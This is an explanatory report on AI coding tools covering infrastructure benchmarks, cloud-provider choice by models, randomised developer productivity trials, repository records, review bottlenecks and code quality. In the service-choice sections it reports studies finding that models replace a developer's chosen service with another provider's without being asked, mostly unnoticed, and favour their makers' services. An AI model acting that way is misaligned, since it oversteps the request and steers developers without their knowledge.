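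Models can also use a scanner's report to correct their files. After GPT-5.4 received the reports and tried again, the share of its valid files that passed Trivy rose from 18% to 61%.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are out of date. The difference between types of error may last longer. An agent that runs validation and planning itself can often correct an invented setting on its next attempt, but it gets no warning about an overly broad permission unless someone has set up a scanner. Scanners also don't check whether the code does what the developer meant.

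### When the cloud no longer matches the code

Suppose the shop's invoices stop working one night, and the on-call engineer fixes a permission by hand on AWS's website. The Terraform files still contain the old permission, so the next time someone runs `apply`, Terraform will restore it and the invoices will break again. Engineers call this mismatch between the files and the live settings "drift". Yang and colleagues interviewed people at a major cloud provider and found that engineers often bypass the code this way because it is faster during an outage or when trying out settings.

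The researchers built an agent, NSync, that reads the cloud provider's log of changes and updates the code to match. They tested it on 372 cases of drift in five Terraform projects, the largest with nearly 2,000 resources. For comparison, they gave the same cases to a general-purpose agent that could edit files and run commands. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The general-purpose agent repaired 49% of the cases on its first attempt and 71% within three, compared with 80% and 97% for NSync. Both used the same model, so the improvement came from the tools and information NSync gave it. The most useful tool replaced Terraform's long and mostly irrelevant output with a short report on the resources that had changed. Without that report, the success rate within three attempts on one of the projects fell from 98% to 60%.

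The general-purpose agent sometimes wrongly concluded that it should remove the mismatch by applying the existing code, which would have undone the engineer's fix.

The test also assumed that every manual change was correct and that the company wanted to keep it. In practice, a manual change may be a proper fix, a temporary workaround or a mistake, and someone has to decide which before an agent writes it into the code.

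### What the tests leave out

None of these benchmarks scored the cost of running the infrastructure. Two designs can pass the same checks even if one costs ten times as much, for example because it keeps every old version of every file for ever. Tarasova and colleagues suggest adding cost simulations to future tests.

The tests also carried little risk of losing data, because Zhang and colleagues deployed each file in an empty account and then deleted everything. A real account contains data that even a small edit can endanger. If an agent renames a database in the Terraform code, Terraform may plan to delete the old database and create an empty one, unless the code also states that both names refer to the same database. The plan would show the deletion, but someone has to read the plan to notice it.

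Permissions are difficult to test because the right answer depends on the company. In one SWE-InfraBench task, the model has to give a program access to every action of a transcription service, on all resources. A model that does this passes, though many security teams would object to granting such broad access. A company also has to decide what the agent itself may do. NSync could only inspect the infrastructure and suggest changes to the code, so its scores don't show how safe it would be to let an agent run `apply` unsupervised.

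Some rules are also not written down anywhere, so an agent can't find them in the code. The shop's accountant may need invoices kept for ten years, or the owner may have promised a large customer that its data will stay in Europe. When a request left out a detail such as the email address for notifications, some models sensibly left it blank for the user to fill in, but DPIaC-Eval penalised them because the deployment failed.

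Finally, no benchmark includes responsibility for an outage. If the invoice system fails at night, an engineer has to understand code that an agent may have written months earlier and decide which risks to take when fixing it.

The tests therefore mostly measure knowledge specific to one vendor, and much less the knowledge that carries over to others. Models could handle most vendor-specific details while engineers still need the knowledge that carries over.

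### Which services models choose

The shop in the invoice example already used AWS, but a developer who starts a new project may let the model choose the provider, sometimes without noticing. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to write Python code for 30 purposes, such as recognising speech or sending marketing emails, and recorded which providers' services appeared in the answers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek V2.5.

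To measure how concentrated the choices were, the researchers used the Gini index, which economists usually apply to incomes. It is 0 if a model uses every provider equally often and approaches 1 if it uses only one of many. The formula is

$$G = \frac{2}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,x_i - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of providers, *x<sub>i</sub>* is the number of times the model used provider *i*, with providers ordered from least to most used, and *T* is the total number of uses across all providers.

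The median index across models and purposes was 0.80. With ten providers and 100 answers, a model would score 0.81 if it used one provider 91 times and each of the others once, and 0.80 if it used two providers 50 times each. The index therefore shows that a few providers dominated, but not how few. It also depends on how many rarely used providers are on the list.

Real markets are concentrated too, so comparing the models' choices with market shares is a better test of bias than concentration alone. Microsoft's Azure had about 23% of the cloud market, but only 2% of the code that the models wrote for cloud hosting used it. Amazon's share of the code was over 30%, close to its 32% of the market. The prompts may have affected these results, because they asked for "open-source services", an odd way to request something from a commercial cloud provider.

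When the researchers gave models existing code to work on, the models replaced the developer's chosen service with another provider's in 2% of their answers, without being asked to. The tasks included fixing a bug, adding a test and translating the code into Java. The replacements were most common in debugging and translation. In an accompanying study, 87% of the participants didn't notice such changes.

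In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour their own makers, which *The Invisible Hand* wasn't designed to do. Their benchmark, VIBENCH, has 20 tasks for which several cloud companies offer comparable services. The researchers tested ten models connected with Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba. For comparison, they used three models from companies with no known ties to those providers: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They didn't test any Anthropic models.

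The bias is the difference between the two groups' rates. If a Google model chose Google's services 60% of the time and the comparison models chose them 40% of the time, the bias would be 20 percentage points. This roughly accounts for Google's general popularity.

When the models wrote a single piece of code, six of the ten showed a statistically significant preference for their maker's or partner's services. The preference was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 19 points, followed by Amazon's Nova Pro at 12. It was usually stronger when models worked as agents and built a project of ten files, reaching 39 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 31 for Nova Pro and 18 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a slight preference against Google's services in single pieces of code but favoured them by 16 points as an agent.

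Models also tended to stay with the company they chose first. In one project, the first files send messages between programs, and later files translate text and store documents, which could easily use another company's services. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google in a project's first file, it chose Google 90% of the time in the later, unrelated files.

These results don't show that anyone designed the models to behave this way. Google's models may have been trained on more good examples of code for Google's services, though the effect on developers who receive the code is much the same whether or not the behavior was intended.

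### One vendor or several

A strong default can make an engineer's work simpler. An agent that picks a hosting service for the choir website and sets it up saves the founders from comparing alternatives. If it also takes the database, file storage and monitoring from the same vendor, the founders have one bill and one system of permissions. Catal and colleagues suggest that the spread of early choices could lead to dependence on one vendor, but many engineers would make the same choices on purpose.

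Companies still depend on their vendors, because some parts of a system, such as the choir site's permission rules, are hard to move. Founders who never compared vendors may not discover this until prices rise. Agents could make leaving cheaper by rewriting the code for another vendor, but the company would still have to move its data and retrain its staff. VIBENCH recorded which services appeared in the code but not the cost of replacing them, so the size of this risk is unknown.

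Models' default choices can also split a project across providers. If the choir site runs on AWS and a Gemini model adds speech recognition from Google, the founders have a second cloud account, with its own permissions and prices. Existing code probably makes this less likely. When Catal and colleagues gave three models a first file that already used a particular provider, the later files mostly used the same one, and did so more often when that provider was the model's maker or partner.

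Specific instructions also help. The models tested in *The Invisible Hand* replaced the developer's chosen service about 30% of the time on a set of prompts that included many known to trigger substitutions. Telling the models to use the chosen service cut the rate to 10%, but asking them to be fair and objective raised it to 44%. Developers can give the specific instruction only if they know which service they want, and that still takes some knowledge of the alternatives.

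## Randomised experiments with developers

Benchmarks test a model on its own, but an engineer using a model also has to write the request, wait for the answer, check it and fix any mistakes. Researchers have tested whether developers work faster with AI tools by randomly choosing who may use them.

Developers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, just as the firms that bought Copilot early differed from the rest. Randomly assigning developers to work with or without AI should make the two groups alike on average in everything but the tool. With few participants, one group may still get faster developers or easier tasks by chance. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data. If that range includes zero, the tool may have made no difference. Even with random assignment, the result may not hold for other developers doing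 other work.

### Early trials of autocomplete

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment from May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release. They hired 95 freelancers to write a very simple JavaScript web server that had to pass 12 automated tests. They randomly assigned 45 of them to use Copilot, and the other 50 could use anything else, including internet search and Stack Overflow.

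Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without took 161, a 56% reduction. The confidence interval for the reduction ran from 21% to 89%, so the true effect could have been much smaller. The averages also exclude the 25 people who didn't finish. Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more, but the evidence fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

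Most of the researchers worked for GitHub or Microsoft, which had an interest in the result because they make Copilot. The task was also small, and developers had no existing code to understand or colleagues to satisfy.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary work instead. Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer had each given Copilot to a random selection of developers before deciding how widely to adopt it. The three trials took place in 2022 and 2023 and covered 4,867 developers. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

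Many developers ignored the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails months later raised the share to 42.5%. Comparing everyone with access to everyone without it would therefore understate Copilot's effect on its users. The researchers corrected for this by scaling up the difference. For example, if access raised a group's output by 10% but only 40% of the group used Copilot because of it, the effect on those users would be 25%.

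The combined estimate was 26% more pull requests, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points (a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%). The company estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, but only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero. Before the trial, developers at Microsoft averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, so the gain there was about one extra a month.

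Accenture had also begun an earlier trial, but abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. The trial's estimated effect was negative and very imprecise. When Cui and colleagues included this trial, partly guessing who had used Copilot, the combined gain fell to 21%.

Developers might open more pull requests but write worse code. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a somewhat larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, which is a good sign. At Accenture, however, developers built their code (turned it into a program they could run) nearly twice as often, and a smaller share of those builds succeeded. They may have been accepting Copilot's suggestions and then running the code to see whether it worked.

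Microsoft's data also showed larger gains for developers who were junior, new to the company or previously less productive. New hires were more likely to try Copilot. Junior hiring has since fallen, even though these gains might seem to make juniors better value for employers.

### Experienced developers on their own projects

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who maintained large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

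The developers listed bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip for each task then determined whether they could use AI. Each developer therefore did some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in skill between developers mattered less. Of the 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, 136 allowed AI. The developers recorded their screens, reported their own times and earned $150 an hour.

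When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, often through its chat or agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Only 44% had used Cursor before, so METR gave the developers some training.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a wide confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, so this estimate adjusts for difficulty using the developers' own forecasts. Without that adjustment, tasks in the AI group took 34% longer on average.

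Becker and colleagues also watched and labelled many hours of the recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

The researchers considered about 20 possible causes and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and so may have used it where it didn't help. They already knew their projects well, the projects were large and complicated, and the AI's output was unreliable. The AI also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why some odd-looking code has to stay as it is. With only 16 developers, the trial couldn't establish how much each cause contributed.

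Developers may still have benefited from AI despite the slowdown. Some said that working with it took less effort, and a tired person may reasonably prefer the easier way even if a task takes two hours instead of an hour and forty minutes. The researchers also cautioned that newer tools could speed up the same people on the same projects.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Before starting, developers in METR's experiment expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had saved them 20%, but it had actually made the tasks take 19% longer. Outside experts also expected AI to save time. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

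*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports a gap of 43 percentage points between the developers' forecast and the result, and contrasts this with the earlier Copilot experiment, where the tool did very well on a self-contained task. Participants in that experiment underestimated the gain instead. Their average estimate was that Copilot raised productivity by 35%, well below the measured gain.

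The group without Copilot gave the same average estimate, 35%, after watching a one-minute video. METR's developers barely changed their estimates after many hours of use. In both trials, people's estimates may have reflected their expectations of AI more than their experience.

This affects how much weight to give the many studies that ask developers how much AI helps. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed research on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something related to it. Results based on opinions were mostly positive, while objective measurements produced many more neutral and negative results.

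### The repeat in late 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. It had 57 participants, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The new participants worked on a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer.

This time, tasks took returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), according to METR (2026). For new participants, the estimate was 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the results alone don't establish that AI made either group faster.

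METR considers the data a weak signal of AI's effect, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI would cut seven of them to 55 minutes each and the other three to ten minutes each, saving 31% of the time overall. If the developer keeps those three out of the experiment, the researchers will measure a saving of only 8%.

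Other problems probably also made the gain from AI look smaller. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, working without AI looked faster than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept the study's rules. METR therefore thinks its estimates are likely a lower bound on the true gain.

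Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task takes. If a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, but does something else for the forty minutes in between, the task could be recorded as taking ten minutes or fifty.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, analysed the published data and found a 6% speedup overall. On tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, the speedup was 12%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped these more, which gave an estimated speedup of about 20%. These assumptions were deliberately generous, since nobody has data on the work that developers kept out of the trial.

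METR has also tried methods that don't involve random assignment. Using transcripts from seven of its own technical staff, METR (2026) estimated that in January 2026 Claude Code sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. It treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the benefit, because people choose tasks that suit the agent and wouldn't have done some of them without it.

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart might add little to the project. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the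 first trial.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

A developer who uses AI to work with an unfamiliar tool may finish the job without learning how the tool works. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once, such as fetching records while a timer runs. Developers routinely learn new libraries, which are packages of ready-made code.

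All participants had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution if asked. Everyone had 35 minutes for two short tasks, and then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group finished in about 23 minutes on average, compared with about 25 for the group without AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time before completing the second task, while everyone with AI completed it, so the time limit may have hidden part of AI's advantage.

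The quiz showed a clearer difference, with the AI group scoring a statistically significant 4.15 points lower out of 27. The paper describes this as 17%, although 4.15 points is nearer to 15% of the total. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had made a median of three mistakes during the tasks, against one for those with AI, and probably learned from correcting them.

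The researchers also sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
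| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the table can't show that asking better questions caused the higher scores. More curious or capable developers may have asked more. The table does suggest that the loss isn't inevitable. Typing the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to what people learned.

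In an earlier pilot with 20 people, unlike in the main study, the AI group was significantly faster. Many of those without AI had struggled with ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints to the main study. AI's advantage in the pilot may have come largely from details that a few lines of documentation could also supply.

The quiz is relevant to engineers who use AI to work with tools they don't know, because it tested understanding concepts, reading code and finding errors, skills they need to review an agent's work. It left out writing code, partly because anyone can look up syntax. Someone who lets an agent write the permission rules for a new cloud service might likewise get a working result without learning enough to find the fault when it stops working.

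But not every tool is worth learning. If a small firm connects to an email service once and never touches the code again, an hour spent understanding it may be wasted, and an agent might be able to repair it later. Learning is more worthwhile if the engineer will use the tool for years or if a failure would be expensive. The experiment also measured knowledge only within about an hour, and participants had less reason to learn Trio than if their jobs had depended on it. The researchers expect agents to reduce learning even more than a chat assistant does, but they didn't test agents. Anthropic, which supported the study through a fellowship programme, suggests that AI may speed up work people already know how to do while making it harder for them to learn new skills.

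### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Work | Tool | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One small set task | Copilot autocomplete, 2022 | 56% less time | 21% to 89% less |
| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary work at three companies | Copilot autocomplete, 2022–23 | 26% more pull requests | About 6% to 46% more |
| Becker and colleagues | Own tasks in familiar projects | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
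| METR, returning developers | Own tasks | Newer tools, including agents, late 2025 | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, new developers | Own tasks | Newer tools, including agents, late 2025 | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |
| Shen and Tamkin | Two set tasks with an unfamiliar library | GPT-4o chat assistant | About two minutes faster | Includes zero |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. If pull requests stayed the same size, completing 26% more of them per week would mean spending about 21% less time on each. But Becker and colleagues point out that developers with AI might split their work into smaller pull requests, which would raise the number without anyone getting more done. Timing tasks defined beforehand avoids this problem.

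The choice of task also matters. Many people have published code for a basic web server, so a model has probably been trained on numerous examples. Google ran a trial with 96 of its engineers on a harder task, which *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) describes as complex and typical of a large company. AI saved the engineers about 21% of their time, much less than in the web-server experiment.

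AI tools help less when developers already know the code well. METR's developers slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. A newcomer to the same project might have spent an hour looking for a file that an AI tool could have found in a minute. In *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) propose that gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature projects, and that this explains most of the disagreement between studies. No study they reviewed was designed to test the idea. METR's repeat experiment doesn't clearly support it, because the new participants, some of whom worked on younger projects, had a smaller estimated gain than the returning ones. That comparison is uncertain, though, because the intervals overlap and both groups withheld tasks.

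The tools also improved between trials. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) classifies all the earlier productivity studies it reviews as tests of autocomplete or chat. That is true of the Copilot trials but less so of METR's, in which some developers used Cursor's agent and, later, Claude Code or Codex. The change from a 19% slowdown to an estimated 18% speedup among returning developers is consistent with better tools, though only ten of the original 16 came back and they chose which tasks to submit. Much stronger models have since come out, so the early-2025 slowdown is poor evidence about the tools of late 2026.

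Trials that need a group to work without AI are also becoming harder to run. Microsoft ended its trial early because developers in the comparison group wanted Copilot. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning.

### Why faster work doesn't reveal pay

The web-server experiment paid people by speed, with $80 for finishing in 61 to 90 minutes and $20 for taking more than 150. At the groups' average times, 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, Copilot was worth $60. But the researchers had set these payments in advance. If every freelancer had Copilot, a client could offer $20 for the same job, and a freelancer who took 71 minutes would still earn more per hour than one who used to take 161.

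METR paid developers by the hour, so a developer who finished a task sooner earned less for it. A company developer on a monthly salary might earn the same after becoming faster. The employer could keep the savings, lower its prices, order more software or give raises, and Peng and colleagues say it is unclear how such gains would be shared. In its survey, METR points out that employers capture the value AI adds to their employees' work.

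An experiment also gives the tool to only some developers, while the rest of the market stays much the same. Once most developers have the tool, using it no longer gives anyone an advantage over the others, and pay depends on how much more software customers want at the lower cost and how many people can produce it. So even if an experiment measured a 50% time saving perfectly, wages could still rise or fall.

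## Records of code written, reviewed and released

Most of the experiments stopped when a developer finished a task or opened a pull request. Records from GitHub and from companies' project-tracking systems also show whether code passed review and reached a release. But the developers in these records were not assigned tools at random, so researchers have to find suitable developers or firms to compare them with.

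### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers who worked on public GitHub projects between 2022 and early 2026. They used Microsoft's internal records to date when people started using Copilot, and traces in public code to date the adoption of other tools. For example, Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md when it starts, so they took a developer's first commit to such a file as the date of adoption.

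The study matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. For example, someone who started using Claude Code in June 2025, after making three commits a week that spring, might be compared with someone who made three a week in spring 2024. Developers from 2025 with no visible AI tool would have been a worse comparison group, because many of them were probably using AI privately.

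The table shows the average increase in weekly activity five to seven months after adoption.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Agent alongside the developer | Agent working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
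| Releases | 10% | 20% | None possible | 30% |

Commits rose by roughly 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers also had an agent working alongside them, and 180% with all three tools. The number of projects rose by only about 50% and releases by 30%. These totals add up effects from different groups of developers, and the autocomplete group dates from 2022, so no single group showed them.

AI may write wordier code than people do, which would inflate the figures in the first two rows. But that can't explain why releases rose so much less than commits, because each commit counts once regardless of its length.

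The number of releases is also an imperfect measure, because a team that releases every Friday still makes one release a week even if each contains twice as many new features. The figures cover only the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI, so they leave out anyone whom AI helped to publish their first.

Claude Code's adopters made 29% more releases, but the estimates for Codex and for Copilot's interactive agent were close to zero. Claude Code's users may have been more skilled to begin with, so the difference doesn't show that Claude Code is the better tool.

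### Finished work at 718 companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The records cover about 300 million events, such as commits, meetings and completed tasks, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The paper compares firms that had adopted AI with firms that adopted it later or not at all.

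After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and made 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. Earlier assistants, which suggested code or answered questions, had smaller effects of 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the effect on commits was clearly different from zero.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work using data from Jira, an issue tracker. A request such as the downloadable invoice would be one "issue", which the team marks as resolved once the code is live. The number of resolved issues rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but this could have been due to chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The number of completed features and projects didn't clearly rise either.

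Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, because a simple count would miss some of the gain if teams had started taking on bigger issues. They found no change in the average predicted time.

The study also found no clear effect on employment. For agents, the data rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce, but they don't rule out a fall of up to 13.8% in its engineering workforce. Because the study compares adopters with non-adopters, it would also miss any decline that affected both equally.

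The increases in coding are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because of what counts as adoption. In an earlier post on the same data, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from a firm's first use of a business licence for Copilot or Cursor, even if most of its engineers didn't use the tool yet. If agents raised users' pull requests by 65%, as in the GitHub data, but only 35% of a company's engineers used them, the company's total would rise by 23%, the same as Chen and Stratton's estimate. A 20% rise in users' releases would likewise become 7% for the whole company, within their 12% limit. The 35% is invented, but the example suggests that the two studies may disagree less than they seem to.

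Demirer and colleagues also averaged the percentage changes of individual developers. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average change is 55%, although together they make only 11% more commits. The least active quarter of agent users more than tripled their commits, while the most active quarter, who had averaged about 20 a week, increased theirs by 62%. Company engineers are probably more like the most active quarter.

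The owner of a small public project can often merge a change without asking anyone, while a company engineer usually has to wait for a colleague's approval and work with code that other people wrote years ago.

### New apps and their users

To see whether the extra code reached users, Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, although this growth began before agents were available. New apps on Google Play had fallen for years, to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed little change.

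People didn't use new apps more overall. The total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat or fell in all the marketplaces. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86% during 2025.

If the number of new apps rises from 40,000 to 60,000 a month while the share that gets at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number that gets at least ten ratings stays at 8,400. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps aren't very good or people haven't found them yet.

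App store data also misses a lot of useful software. A download button for invoices improves an existing online shop but doesn't count as a new app. A company's homemade holiday-booking system would never appear in an app store, and an app that one choir uses every week might have no ratings.

### More work for reviewers

Gergely wrote in *The Pulse*, a newsletter issue for software engineers, that engineering directors began around January 2026 to describe code review as the new bottleneck. Chen and Stratton's records support this. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

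*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year, and the company put no limit on how much developers could use the tools. By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. Average spending on Claude Code had risen from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856.

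The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, even though a target like this tempts people to do so. They also worked about one more day a month, but this explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The company's pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by using AI to review code. AI reviewed 19% of pull requests before the target and 84% by the end, while the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The typical reviewer wrote about as many reviews with comments each month as before, but approved about twice as many pull requests without comment. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed with comments therefore fell from 39% to 21%.

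AI reviewers may not fully replace people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 56.5% of human reviewers' code suggestions, a significantly higher share than for AI agents. The agents made more suggestions, however, so many of theirs may still have been useful. Reviewing also teaches engineers how their colleagues' code works, which they miss when only an AI reviews it.

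### How a bottleneck limits output

Economists use a constant-elasticity formula to describe how far more of one input can raise output when the other stays fixed. In Demirer and colleagues' version, AI multiplies the amount of code that enters a stage such as review by *A*, while human effort at that stage stays the same. The stage's output then changes by this factor:

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

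The weight *θ* measures how much output depends on the incoming code. With equal weights, *θ* is 0.5, and 1% more code initially raises output by 0.5%. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily code can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for review.

With *σ* = 0.25, *ρ* is −3. If AI doubles the amount of code, the part in brackets is 0.5 × 2<sup>−3</sup> + 0.5 = 0.5625. Raising this to the power of −1/3 gives 1.21, so output rises by 21%. If the amount of code grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero, which leaves 0.5<sup>−1/3</sup> = 1.26. Output can therefore rise by at most 26%, and the first doubling of code accounts for most of that increase.

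| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from doubling the code | Gain from unlimited code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 700% |
| 1 | 41% | No limit |

The elasticity has little effect on the gain from doubling the code but a very large effect on the upper limit. The weight also matters. Demirer and colleagues estimated it at 0.75, which gives a gain of 43% from doubling the code and an upper limit of 59%.

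Those figures are for a single step, but the researchers' model has five steps between lines of code and releases. Applying the formula at each step turns autocomplete's 228% increase in code into a 9% increase in releases, close to the 10% in the data. The researchers chose *θ* and *σ* to fit autocomplete's effects, so this match doesn't independently confirm the model. The model implies that even unlimited code from autocomplete would raise releases by less than 10%. Agents working alongside developers raised releases by 20%, probably because agents also help with later steps.

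Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that human effort on each task stays fixed. Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 reviewing it, and each change needs one hour of each, so the engineer finishes 20 changes a week. If AI halves the writing time but the engineer still reviews for only 20 hours, the engineer still finishes 20 changes. But each change now takes only an hour and a half in total, so by moving some of the saved time to review, the engineer could finish almost 27 changes in the same 40 hours, a third more. The researchers acknowledge that developers would adjust their time like this, but leave it out because it would make the model too hard to solve.

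Better models could relax the limit by making fewer mistakes, so that each change needs less review, or by doing more of the review and release work themselves. If AI doubled both the code written and the code people could review in an hour, the formula would give twice the output at any elasticity. The estimate of 0.25 comes from autocomplete in 2022 and may not hold for newer tools. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers expect AI to address the bottlenecks as it improves.

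### Code quality

Faster coding can also make a project harder to maintain. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) studied open-source projects that began accepting pull requests from coding agents, mostly in spring and summer 2025. Developers in 117 of these projects had already used an AI code editor such as Cursor, while the other 401 projects showed no sign of one. The researchers compared both groups with similar projects that had not adopted agents.

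| Change after adopting agents | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 36% more | 3% more |
| Lines added | 77% more | 6% fewer |
| Warnings from a code checker | 18% more | 19% more |
| Complexity score | 35% higher | 43% higher |

The complexity score estimates how hard code is for a person to follow, and it rises when, for example, a program contains conditions within conditions. The score clearly rose in both groups of projects, but in those that already had an AI editor, the changes in speed and warnings could have been due to chance.

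This suggests that a project gets most of the gain in speed from its first AI tool, while each new tool can still make the code more complex. However, the projects with AI editors were more popular and active, so their maintainers may have been slower to accept changes from agents. Complexity in this group had begun to rise two months before the first pull request from an agent, so agents can't have caused all of the increase.

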